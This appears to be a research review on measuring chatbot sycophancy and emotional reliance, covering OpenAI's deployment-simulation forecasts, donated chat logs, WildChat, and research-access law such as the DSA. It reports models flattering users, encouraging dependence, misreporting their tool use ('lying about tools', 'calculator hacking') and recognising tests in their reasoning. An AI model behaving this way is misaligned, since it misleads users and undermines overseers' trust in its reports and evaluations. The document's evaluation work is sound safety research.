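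These researchers could, however, check the labels against the messages. They read every message the language model had flagged for the two most sensitive codes, and confirmed 69 of 81 for suicidal thoughts but only 82 of 133 for violent thoughts. Clio uses different models and definitions, so its error rate may be quite different. But Anthropic's researchers can't check its results on private conversations in this way.

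### Do people know how much they rely on AI?

Cheng and colleagues studied a more ordinary form of reliance, which they call "oracle" use: asking a chatbot to supply an interpretation, judgment, decision or finished message on a personal matter. For example, asking whether your manager was unfair to criticize you is oracle use, but asking what might make such criticism fair or unfair is not, because you still have to decide for yourself.

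The researchers recruited 52 people in the United States who exported their ChatGPT or Claude histories, a method called data donation. An LLM judge sorted the 140,834 messages into four oracle roles, four roles that left more of the thinking to the user, and a category for everything else. The share of oracle requests rose between December 2022 and August 2026.

Before seeing the results, participants ranked the roles by how often they used AI in each. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most frequent role, and random guessing among the eight roles would have produced six or seven correct answers. As a group, they ranked "decision-maker" fourth, but it was the most common role in their logs. In the "deliberator" role, the AI lays out different perspectives without choosing one. Participants ranked it second, but it was second from last in the logs.

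Afterwards, 35 participants expressed surprise, and one wrote, "I knew I used it a lot, but not 66% of the time!" Twenty-three said they used AI more than they would like, and 25 thought their use was about right. The most common plan, mentioned by 19, was to rely on AI less in this way.

Some of that discomfort may have come from the personal report's label for oracle use, "Tell me what to think or do". The category also includes asking for a draft email about a deadline, which many people would consider a convenience. Only 52 of the 139 people who qualified finished the study, so the donors may have been unusually curious about their habits. Still, the gap between memory and logs is a reason to be cautious about trials that measure reliance only by questionnaire.

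Cheng and colleagues also analysed a three-week trial that randomly assigned 1,015 people to a sycophantic, challenging or balanced chatbot. Oracle requests made up 5.4% of messages to the sycophantic chatbot, 5.5% to the challenging one and 4.4% to the balanced one. The sycophantic and challenging chatbots therefore both led to roughly a quarter more oracle use than the balanced one, even though a sycophancy benchmark would rank those two at opposite ends.

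Reliance also depends on what people think they are talking to. In another experiment, 520 people discussed a personal decision with a language model, but researchers told some of them it was a human participant. Oracle requests made up 20.0% of users' messages when they were told it was an AI and 11.1% when they were told it was human. The model was instructed to imitate a person when it was presented as human, so its style may explain part of the difference. The rest would come from users' expectations, which a test of the model's replies can't measure.

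### Can the companies' figures be compared?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published figures on emotional attachment to their chatbots, and the figures look more similar than they are. Platformer and DIGIT reported OpenAI's figures, which date from October 2025. Anthropic's come from the December 2025 conversations.

| Company | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Potentially heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% of weekly users |
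| OpenAI | The same | 0.03% of messages |
| Anthropic | Severe attachment | About 0.08% of conversations |
| Anthropic | Moderate attachment | About 0.2% of conversations |

A share of users can't be converted into a share of conversations without knowing how many conversations each user has and how many of those show the behavior. Suppose 10,000 people have 20 conversations each in a week, and 15 people, or 0.15%, show signs of attachment. The rate is 0.0075% of conversations if each of the 15 shows these signs in only one conversation, and 0.15% if they show them in all 20.

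The definitions differ too. OpenAI counted attachment that seemed to come at the expense of a user's relationships, well-being or obligations, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Says Hundreds of Thousands of ChatGPT Users May Show Signs of Manic or Psychotic Crisis Every Week*. Anthropic's "severe" level covers people whose sense of self is bound up with the AI, and its "moderate" level includes remarks such as "you understand me better than anyone". An earlier Anthropic estimate, that 2.9% of Claude conversations are affective, is far higher because it includes people who only want advice or support.

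OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) gives a weekly audience of more than 900 million. If the share of users showing signs of heightened attachment were still what OpenAI reported in October, that would be about 1.35 million people each week.

To compare companies, researchers would need to apply the same definitions to each company's logs and count in the same unit. Sharma and colleagues have published their rating instructions for this purpose. They expect rates to differ between chatbots partly because the models behave differently and partly because they attract different people, so researchers would still need to separate these two effects.

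## Can tests before release predict how a model behaves with real users?

Conversation logs show how a model behaves only after people have started using it, which was too late for the flattering GPT-4o update. Most tests before release can't predict how often a behaviour will occur, because testers choose prompts that are likely to cause trouble. OpenAI says in its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report for that model, that error rates on its hard prompts don't represent average traffic.

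In June 2026, OpenAI described an alternative called deployment simulation, in which a new model answers messages that real people sent to its predecessor. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations to forecast the behaviour of the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason at some length before they reply.

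### Replaying old conversations

The method has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent traffic, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, then have an LLM judge mark which replies show any of 20 known kinds. The share of replies marked for each kind is the forecast.
4. Freeze the forecasts and the judge's instructions.
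5. After release, have the same judge mark a sample of the new model's real replies, and compare.

Suppose someone spent five messages telling GPT-5.2 about a breakup, then asked whether to text their ex. GPT-5.4 receives the whole conversation, including GPT-5.2's earlier replies, and writes its own answer to the last message, but the user never sees that answer.

Williams and colleagues first registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered their main GPT-5.4 forecasts on 20 April, after its release but before anyone on the team had looked at the results. They made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in hindsight.

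### How far off were the forecasts?

Some of the 20 behaviours turn up once in 100,000 replies and others several hundred times, so an error of 10 per 100,000 could be trivial or enormous. Williams and colleagues therefore measure errors as multiples. If *f* is the forecast rate and *o* the observed one,

multiplicative error = the larger of *f* / *o* and *o* / *f*

A perfect forecast has an error of 1. If the true rate is 10, forecasts of 5 and 20 both have an error of 2.

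The least accurate forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 replies and the observed rate was 35.2, an error of a factor of about 21. Most forecasts were far more accurate. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI's summary for general readers, gives a median error of a factor of 1.5.

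The researchers compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing tests, which reuse real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Only nine of the 20 categories had such a test, and all nine covered forbidden content such as hate or sexual material. Nine categories and three releases make 27 cases, and in 13 of these the real rate changed by at least 1.5-fold. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13, compared with 7 for the existing tests.

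Three of the hard prompts' six misses were ties on extremism. No model failed those prompts, so they couldn't indicate a rise or a fall, and the researchers counted that as wrong. Without extremism, the simulation's lead shrinks, with 9 of 10 predictions correct against 7 of 10 for the hard prompts. Still, all-zero results are no use for forecasting, and extremist content in real traffic rose about 18-fold with GPT-5.1, though only to 2 per 100,000 replies.

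Across all 60 combinations of category and release, the logarithms of the forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91. Much of this high correlation comes from knowing which behaviours are common and which are rare, and the previous model's rates contain most of that information. For GPT-5.4 alone, the rates in the paper's appendix give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for the previous model's rates.

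### Does it beat assuming that nothing changes?

Anyone can make a free forecast by assuming that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. To compare this with the simulation, Williams and colleagues scored both by how surprising the real results were under each forecast. If the forecast rate is *p* and the judge marks *K* of *N* real replies, the score is

−[*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)] / *N*

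and lower is better. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66 in a test of whether it was better). It did therefore not beat the assumption of no change overall.

The simulation did better where rates had changed more. Its multiplicative error was smaller than that of a "no change" prediction in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by at least 1.5-fold, but in only 3 of the other 9. Developers care most about big changes, but grouping the categories this way favours the simulation because it selects cases where "no change" was wrong, and nobody knows before release which cases those will be.

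The simulation's advantage over the hard prompts is also less certain than it first looked. The researchers forecast rates from the hard prompts by fitting a line relating earlier models' test scores to their production rates. In the blind analysis, the simulation was ahead in eight of the nine categories (p = 0.006). The researchers then found a mistake in their hard-prompt calculations, and correcting it reduced the lead to six of nine (p = 0.047). Because they made the correction after seeing the results, they don't treat the final figure as confirmation.

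### Emotional reliance

Sycophancy was not among the 20 categories. The closest was "emotional reliance", which covers replies that encourage harmful dependency, exclusivity or manipulation in the user's relationship with the chatbot. It applies to what the chatbot writes, not to the emotional dependence a user feels. Two other categories are also relevant. "Mental health" covers replies that mirror or reinforce delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs, and another covers claims of real-world experiences, such as a chatbot saying it has visited a city.

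The table gives rates per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, with two other categories for comparison.

| Category | Simulation's forecast | Previous model's rate | Observed rate | Simulation's error | Error if assuming no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 10.6 | 12.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Mental health | 3.1 | 3.5 | 5.2 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Claims of real-world experiences | 15.4 | 49.0 | 34.5 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
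| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 | 20.7 | 3.2 |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

The simulation correctly forecast that GPT-5.4 would misreport its use of tools about three times as often as GPT-5.2. But in all three categories related to companionship or flattery, its forecasts were less accurate than assuming no change. For emotional reliance, the forecast was slightly below GPT-5.2's real rate, but the real rate rose about two and a half times.

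Chance can't explain that error. The forecast drew on roughly 200,000 conversations, so its rate of 10.6 per 100,000 means about 21 marked replies, while the observed rate of 32.1 would have produced about 64. The mental health forecast rests on about six replies where the observed rate would have produced ten, a difference chance could easily explain.

The miss on emotional reliance barely affects the overall score, because common behaviours count for more in it. The simulation's shortfall against the no-change forecast was about 17 times as large for calculator hacking as for emotional reliance. A developer could therefore improve the method's average score considerably without getting better at forecasting how often a chatbot encourages dependence.

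The conversations may also leave out many of the users who matter most here, because Williams and colleagues used only chats from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and excluded Temporary Chats. Someone confiding in ChatGPT about a marriage has more reason than most to opt out of sharing data or use a Temporary Chat. The study also covered only Thinking models, but OpenAI has since said that the vast majority of ChatGPT use is at the lowest reasoning settings.

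### Where the errors come from

A forecast can be wrong because people send the new model different messages, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions of the real product. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 again after its release, this time on openings from its own conversations.

Suppose the original forecast was 10 per 100,000, the rerun gives 12, and the real rate is 30. The change in messages accounts for a factor of 1.2 (12 / 10) and the unrealistic simulation for a factor of 2.5 (30 / 12), which multiply to the full error of 3. The two errors can also cancel out. If the real rate had been 10, the forecast would have matched it even though each part was off by a factor of 1.2, in opposite directions.

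The simulation was the main cause of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the biggest remaining error would have been about 2.5. The error for emotional reliance was 3.0, so an unrealistic simulation must have contributed there too. The researchers suspect the main problem was that they generated replies with different software from the live product's, which they have since fixed.

Changes in what people ask will be harder to remove. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical behaviour varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next, though updates to the system prompt may explain part of that. They now think using only the most recent conversations would have been better.

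OpenAI has begun publishing such forecasts with its releases. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), the company predicts that GPT-5.6 Sol will give about 40% fewer unacceptable replies than GPT-5.5 in the mental health category, down from 0.03% to 0.02% of replies. It also reports a median error of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour such as misreporting its work. But OpenAI measured those errors by simulating GPT-5.5 on its own conversations, which is easier than forecasting a new model.

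OpenAI couldn't fairly check the GPT-5.5 forecasts it published in April because it had since changed the simulation too much. Committing to a forecast in advance helps only if the developer can still measure the outcome the same way later.

### Can the model tell that it is being tested?

A model that detects a test may behave better than it would with a real user. Replaying real conversations should make tests harder to detect. To check this, Williams and colleagues had a separate copy of GPT-5.2 classify transcripts of that model's work as tests or real use.

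| Source of the transcript | Share classified as a test |
|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1% |
| Six groups of conventional tests | 98.9% to 100% |

The conventional tests were recognizable as tests from their format, such as a request for a file called "solution.py". In many of the real conversations that the copy misclassified as tests, users were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

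A model may be able to spot a test when asked without thinking about it unprompted. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 mentioned being tested for good behaviour in 27% of transcripts from tests for scheming, compared with 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of simulated ones. The judge also concluded more often in the scheming tests that this awareness had affected what the model did.

The conventional tests covered coding, mathematics, scheming and cheating, but not flattery. A made-up message in a flattery benchmark, about a quarrel or a candle business for example, looks much more like a real user's message than an exam question does. Flattery benchmarks may therefore be harder for a model to recognize as tests, but the study doesn't examine this.

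Newer models may recognize simulations more often. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test that replayed more than 54,000 coding tasks from the company's own staff. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original work, which a mix of models had done. Coding is especially hard to simulate because another language model has to invent many of the responses from files and websites. Ordinary chats need less invention, so these figures may not apply to them.

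### A version that outsiders can run

Researchers outside OpenAI can't replay its private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of about a million chats from 2023 and 2024. Users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for agreeing to make their anonymized conversations public.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, had five OpenAI models each write a new final reply to about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the rates of 19 kinds of misbehaviour with those in production. The two sets of rates had a correlation of 0.65 on a log scale, and the forecasts were typically off by a factor of about three. The range containing 95% of the forecasts extended to about 11 times too high or too low.

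WildChat also gives some idea of which model is worse. When Sheahan and Carroll ranked the five models on each behaviour, the average rank correlation between WildChat and production was 0.57. In the main paper, Williams and colleagues found that tests on WildChat correctly identified the better of two models 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The method is weak on agentic tasks, in which a model takes many steps using tools such as a browser or a code editor. In the six categories most closely related to these tasks, errors were about 37 times as large as in the others. About two thirds of the sampled WildChat conversations contain at most two user messages, and 3% consist only of a greeting.

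Flattery and companionship occur in ordinary chat, so that weakness matters less for them, but the short conversations could be a problem. A sample of two-message chats has few users who have talked to the chatbot for months. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that people may also avoid intimate subjects when they know strangers will read their conversations. Their study tracked emotional reliance but not sycophancy.

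Outsiders also need large samples. At the rate observed for GPT-5.4, 100,000 replies would contain about 32 cases of encouraging emotional reliance, and 10,000 replies only about three. Sheahan and Carroll used 10,000 prompts per model to compare 15 models from four companies. That was enough because they counted misbehaviour of any sort, but 10,000 prompts would be far too few to rank models on emotional reliance alone.

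An outside group could already run the same procedure by giving a judge instructions for spotting flattery. The result would be a forecast, but only a company with production traffic could check how accurate it was.

### Sycophancy in the lab and in production

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reports sycophancy results for both a fixed set of messages and real traffic from early A/B tests. The fixed messages resembled real ones but were of a kind that could draw a bad reply. On these, the average sycophancy score fell 64%, from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main chat model. In real traffic, sycophantic replies became 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

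The lab test predicted the direction of the change and came close on its size. Its results implied that 36% of the sycophancy would remain, while 31% remained among free users and 25% among paying users. The prediction was too high by factors of about 1.2 and 1.4, which is as accurate as a typical forecast from deployment simulation.

This is encouraging evidence that tests before release can predict behaviour with real users, but it is a single comparison between two models from one company. OpenAI had also trained GPT-5 against a sycophancy score on conversations similar to real traffic, and a test may work less well on a model whose developer hasn't targeted the behaviour so directly. The company didn't publish the underlying rates, so the 69% fall could be from 10% of replies to 3.1%, or from 1% to 0.31%. We therefore can't tell whether a lab score of 0.052 is close to the share of real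 replies that flatter.

OpenAI's later safety reports give more attention to emotional reliance. The company introduced a test set for it in the October 2025 *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* and has since added tests in which a language model plays a user over a long conversation. *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's report on that model's August update, has no section on sycophancy.

That report does contain a case where lab and production results disagreed. In the simulated conversations, the share of acceptable replies about self-harm fell from 96.7% with the previous model to 90.1% with GPT-5.6 Sol, a statistically significant drop. On emotional reliance, it fell from 98.9% to 96.1%. Yet when OpenAI tried the model on real users, it saw no increase in bad replies on either subject. The company released the model and said it would investigate the difference.

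One possible reason is that the simulated users were deliberately difficult, and a model can get worse at handling such people without changing much for everyone else. The trial with real users may also have been too small. If 32 in 100,000 replies encouraged emotional reliance and the new model raised that rate by half, OpenAI would need roughly 245,000 replies from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. ChatGPT produces that many quickly, but the report doesn't give the size of the trial.

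### What a good forecast would leave out

Deployment simulation regenerates one reply at a time, so the new model always joins a conversation that the old one has shaped. Suppose the old model has spent ten messages telling a candle-maker that he has a gift for business, and he then asks whether to quit his job. In the simulation, the new model answers a man who is already convinced of his talent. After release, it would talk to him from the start, and if it is franker than the old model, he might never ask. Williams and colleagues report that simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve their forecasts in early experiments, but they didn't track sycophancy.

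The same judge marks both the simulated and the real replies, which makes the comparison fair but hides the judge's mistakes. If the judge misses half of all flattering replies, the forecast and the observed rate can both be 10 per 100,000 while the true rate is 20. If it counts sympathy as flattery, the two rates will match just as well, and the developer may train the model to be less sympathetic. In tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, two judges differed more than twofold on the same answers, so the judge's errors could easily be larger than the forecasting error.

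Even with a perfect judge, the method would predict only what the model writes. It could correctly predict that a new model will encourage emotional reliance in 32 of every 100,000 replies, but not how many of the people who read those replies will become dependent on the model.

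## What data do researchers need from developers?

Developers hold most of the data that could show how chatbots affect their users, and how much of it researchers need depends on the question they are studying.

| Question | Data needed | Can outsiders get it without the developer's help? |
|---|---|---|
| Which model flatters more on the same prompts? | API access to each model | Yes |
| How common is flattery in real use? | A representative sample of logs | No, though public and donated chats give a rough idea |
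| Does a person's use change over time? | Each person's conversations, linked over months | Only from people who donate their histories |
| Does the chatbot cause the change? | Random assignment of people to model versions | Only with a chatbot the researchers run themselves |
| Does it harm people? | Outcomes, such as loneliness scores, linked to each person's logs and assigned version | Only for volunteers in the researchers' own studies |

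The last question is the most demanding because it requires matching records person by person. Suppose a company's logs show that 2% of users get heavy flattery, and a separate survey finds that 2% of users are emotionally dependent on the chatbot. The two groups could be the same people or entirely different ones.

Matching doesn't require anyone to read the conversations. Phang and colleagues attached classifier labels and survey answers to users' internal identifiers without storing the text for their study, which let them follow heavy users for three months. Outside researchers could do a lot with a file with one row per conversation, listing a scrambled user number, the date, the topic, the judge's labels and the model version.

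Researchers need to know the model version because a product's behaviour can change while its name stays the same. Anyone who studied "GPT-4o" in the week of its flattering update, for example, would have mixed several versions together. Pulipaka and colleagues found that changing the system prompt alone can make a large difference. Companies that want to keep their prompts secret could publish a code that changes whenever the prompt does, so that researchers know when to split their data.

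Researchers also need to know whether each user had memory turned on, and since when. With memory on, two people can ask the same model the same question on the same day and get different replies, for example because the chatbot has stored details of one person's divorce. Researchers can often do without the stored memories themselves, which may reveal more about a user than any single chat.

Outsiders also lack the hidden reasoning that some models write before they reply. Sheahan and Carroll checked how much this matters by running their forecasts from public chats with and without the reasoning. Without it, the average error rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. Accuracy fell most for concealed uncertainty, where a judge needs to know what the model was unsure about. Flattery is usually visible in the reply, so researchers can probably study it without the reasoning.

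### How many conversations, and how many people?

If a behaviour occurs in a share *p* of conversations, the chance of finding at least one case among *n* conversations is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

Sheahan and Carroll give the example of a behaviour that occurs in about 0.003% of conversations. A sample of 100,000 conversations will contain three cases on average and has a 95% chance of containing at least one.

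Finding three cases of a behaviour in 100,000 conversations shows that it occurs, but not how often. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8 per 100,000. To estimate the rate to within about 20%, researchers would need roughly 96 cases. At three per 100,000, that means 3.2 million conversations, about as many as OpenAI analysed for its 2025 study.

The calculation also assumes that cases are scattered randomly among the conversations, but OpenAI's study found emotional use concentrated in a few people. Suppose the 100,000 conversations come from 5,000 people with 20 each, and the behaviour appears in every conversation of 0.003% of people and in nobody else's. The overall rate is the same, but the sample has only a 14% chance of including even one such person. Sampling one conversation from each of 100,000 people would bring that chance back to 95%.

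Studies of harm count people, and the numbers grow quickly. Suppose 1 in 1,000 users of the current chatbot become badly dependent on it, and researchers suspect that a more flattering version would raise this to 2 in 1,000. For an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people in each group has to be

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

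where *p*₁ is 0.001 and *p*₂ is 0.002. The first bracket comes from the significance level and the desired chance of detection. The second measures how much the counts vary by luck. The answer is about 23,500 people per group, or 47,000 altogether.

The OpenAI–MIT trial had about 327 people per version of the chatbot. Even the French trial, with around 6,000 per group, could reliably detect only a rise from 1 to about 3.4 per 1,000 people. For 47,000 people to finish a trial, researchers would have to recruit about 120,000 if 39% finished, as in the OpenAI–MIT trial. Paying $100 to each person who finished would cost $4.7 million. For OpenAI, 47,000 people is about one in every 19,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users.

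Researchers need fewer people if they recruit those most at risk. Among users for whom the rates were 10 and 20 per 1,000, they would need only about 2,300 per group. But only the company knows who its heaviest users are, so an invitation from the company to those users might help an outside team more than a large batch of logs. The team would have to choose people by their use before the trial, because the assigned chatbot could affect how much they use it afterwards.

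### Five ways to get the data

| Route | Cost to researchers | Selection bias | Privacy risk | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership with a company | Little money if the company pays, but years of work | Low for logs, higher for surveys and trials | Moderate, since the company keeps the raw data | Limited by what the company permits |
| Analysis run by the company | Almost none | Low, apart from users the company leaves out | Low if only totals leave the company | Lowest, since outsiders can't check the results |
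| Data donation | Moderate | High | High for each donor, but few people are exposed | High |
| Chat interface built by researchers | High | High | Moderate, since people know who will see their chats | High |
| Legal compulsion | Legal work and long waits | Low | High without a secure environment | High in principle, though regulators decide what to request |

A company can analyse far more conversations than anyone else, and can do so without showing them to outsiders, as Anthropic does with Clio. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a Microsoft study of conversations with Bing Copilot, describes similar precautions. Automatic filters removed details such as phone numbers and email addresses before the researchers received the data. The researchers worked from files of labels and measurements, and published only figures that covered more than 200 users.

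A minimum group size protects individuals but can also hide a small group that is doing badly. If a problem affects 1 in 1,000 users, a study with the same minimum would need more than 200,000 users to publish anything about the people affected. The company also chooses the questions, so it can drop an embarrassing one or answer it and withhold the result.

Data donation lets researchers study whatever questions they like, provided that users agree to share their chats. Cheng and colleagues have made their donation tool and code public, so another team could repeat their study without asking OpenAI or Anthropic. The main drawback is that donors may not be typical users. Most of the people who qualified for that study didn't finish it, and most of the Character.AI users in the Stanford survey didn't share their chats. People who have something to hide, or who can't face rereading their conversations,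 probably donate less often. Donated chats also cover only past conversations, so they can't show what would have happened with a different chatbot.

Researchers who run their own chat interface can control the model, system prompt and memory settings, and assign people at random. Kirk and colleagues did this in their trial of friendlier and colder chatbots. The WildChat conversations also came from a researcher-run interface. But a research chatbot differs from the commercial product, and someone who has confided in ChatGPT for two years is unlikely to move those conversations to a university's website.

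Sheahan and Carroll propose that companies check public, consented collections of chats against their own private data. Outsiders would then know roughly how far to trust the public collections, and nobody would have to release a private conversation. Sheahan and Carroll's test of WildChat is an example, but it covered only one company's models, and outsiders have to take that company's word for the production rates.

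### The precedent of Meta's election studies

Social media researchers have also needed data from the companies they study. In 2020, Meta worked with outside academics to study how Facebook and Instagram affected that year's US election. Some participants deactivated their accounts for the study, while others saw posts in chronological order instead of the order chosen by Meta's algorithm. The team planned 17 papers and published the first four in July 2023.

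Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observed Meta's 2020 US election research partnership for three years and attended more than 500 hours of meetings. In an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, he called the research rigorous and trustworthy, but he described the arrangement as "independence by permission" and didn't recommend it as a model.

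The academics controlled the design of the studies and the interpretation of the results. They took no money from Meta, though *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, one of the project's papers, reports that Meta paid for recruitment, participants' fees and data collection. Academics who work with social media companies often become temporary employees, which gives them access to raw data. Because these academics refused Meta's money, they didn't have that access and had to check code and watch Meta's staff run analyses on a shared screen.

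Meta could also refuse requests on privacy or legal grounds, and it didn't let the academics invent new features to test. A similar limit on new features would be a serious obstacle for research on flattery, because researchers can switch off a chatbot's memory with an existing setting, but someone would have to build a less flattering model before they could test it.

Another weakness was that the academics didn't know what to ask for. One team wanted data on who follows whom, and Meta refused. After a journal accepted the paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that network data would have been possible and that another team was using a different kind of network data. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was a misunderstanding. Former Meta employees told him that the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer information.

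The order of publication may also have helped Meta. Its researchers suggested finishing the experiments first, which they had expected to show the smallest effects. Experiments were also the quickest to analyse and the easiest to place in a leading journal, so the suggestion could have been innocent. When the papers came out, Nick Clegg, then a senior Meta executive, said they added to evidence that the platforms' key features alone don't cause harmful polarization. The journal *Science* objected to his interpretation, and Wagner agreed with the journal.

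Meta views the partnership more favourably. Its *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) says the outside researchers were fully independent of the company. Wagner's account supports much of this. It also includes the best argument for such partnerships, that the academics couldn't have done these experiments any other way. CITAP's *The 2020 election on Facebook*, from a research centre at the University of North Carolina, praises the team but argues that access shouldn't depend on an invitation that only elite American researchers receive.

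*Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Pierri, Araujo and colleagues, 2025) describes a reanalysis that found Meta had temporarily changed its algorithms around the election, which the original research did not disclose. According to the reanalysis, the change made the platforms look better at curbing misinformation than they normally are. Pierri and colleagues call the reanalysis independent, but it shares an author with their own paper. If the criticism is right, the comparison between the groups was still fair for those months, but one group was using an unusual version of Facebook. A chatbot trial could go wrong in the same way if the developer adjusted a system prompt halfway through, which is another reason for researchers to insist on a record of every change.

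The OpenAI–MIT partnership divided the work differently, giving the MIT researchers much more say in the trial than in the analysis of real use. OpenAI's staff analysed the platform data themselves and consulted the MIT researchers on the survey questions. Both teams designed and ran the trial, and they registered its main questions in advance, which makes it harder for either side to drop an unwelcome one.

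Meta's project found a good way to link survey answers to behaviour. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, surveyed the participants and, for those who consented, matched their answers to records of their web browsing, in aggregated forms fixed beforehand. A chatbot study could use a similar go-between so that the company wouldn't see which users had called themselves lonely and the academics wouldn't see the chats.

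### What the law can force companies to share

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives researchers the strongest right of access. Its Article 40 covers platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, which generally means more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) describe two levels of access. Researchers who are independent of commercial interests can get data that is already public on a service's interface. "Vetted" researchers can also apply for private data if they belong to a research institution, can keep the data secure and will publish their results free of charge.

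Most chatbot conversations are private, so public data is of little use for studying chatbots, and access to private data could be very useful. To qualify for access, research has to concern "systemic risks", which include serious harm to people's mental well-being, so a study of emotional dependence should have a good chance. Companies are supposed to publish catalogues of the data they hold, which would help with the problem Meta's academics had. They should also supply documentation such as changelogs, which could show when a model or system prompt changed.

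On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA). Hajdari (2026), in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, reports that it was the first AI chatbot to come under the DSA's strictest rules and that OpenAI had four months to comply. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect the duties to apply from January 2027.

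It isn't clear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. It is based on the 159.1 million people in the EU who use ChatGPT's search function, but many conversations don't involve a web search. Someone might use search to find a divorce lawyer, then talk to ChatGPT about the marriage for an hour without it. Researchers studying flattery need data from the second conversation. Vermeulen and Lemoine suggest that the chat function may count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess, but this is unsettled. Researchers can't get data this way from companion apps with too few European users to be designated.

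Even a successful application will be slow. The national regulator has 80 working days, or about 16 weeks, to decide whether to send a request to the company, and it can take longer if it explains why. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 about three months after GPT-5.5, so a model could be out of date before the request arrived. The company can then ask for changes, for example because it doesn't have the data. Commercial interests alone aren't a reason to refuse, but Tech Policy Press notes that researchers and regulators have little opportunity to check a company's objections.

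Researchers have been able to apply for vetted access since 29 October 2025. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the non-profit AlgorithmWatch is using it to investigate whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. Pierri and colleagues, some of whom took part in a pilot of the process, expect delays and legal obstruction. They add that researchers need data to win a grant but need a grant to pay for the long application for data.

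Article 40 is also limited to data, so a vetted researcher could study what happened on ChatGPT but couldn't make OpenAI assign people to a less flattering model. The nearest substitute may be to request data from A/B tests the company has already run. These could show whether a more flattering model led to longer conversations or more late-night use, but they probably wouldn't include users' loneliness scores.

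US law gives regulators more access to company information than it gives researchers. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test and monitor their chatbots for harm to children and teenagers. The FTC also asked how they make money from user engagement, which is directly relevant to why a company might want retention hooks.

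These orders are for a general study, with no specific law-enforcement purpose. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) warns that such studies often take years to produce a public report. In October 2026, the FTC also subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the agency wants documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards. Neither the orders nor the subpoenas give researchers any logs, but a detailed FTC report could show which tests the companies have run, and researchers could then ask for the results.

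California's law on companion chatbots, *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), will produce regular but narrow data. Starting on 1 July 2027, operators must report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services and describe how they detect and respond to suicidal thoughts. The state will publish data from these reports, which can't contain personal information.

A count of referrals is hard to interpret by itself. If an app reports 5,000 referrals one year and 10,000 the next, it may have more users in crisis, more users altogether, or better detection. The law doesn't require operators to report the number of users or conversations, or anything about flattery or attempts to keep people talking. It does require them to give users they know to be minors a reminder to take a break at least every three hours. Operators will be able to see whether those users then log off, but they don't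 have to report it.

More state laws may follow. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety and warns of a patchwork of rules. Ambrose's main concerns are the burden on companies and the failure to protect children. A patchwork would also hinder research, because researchers couldn't combine or compare figures if each state defined a crisis or a companion chatbot differently.

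### Privacy and consent

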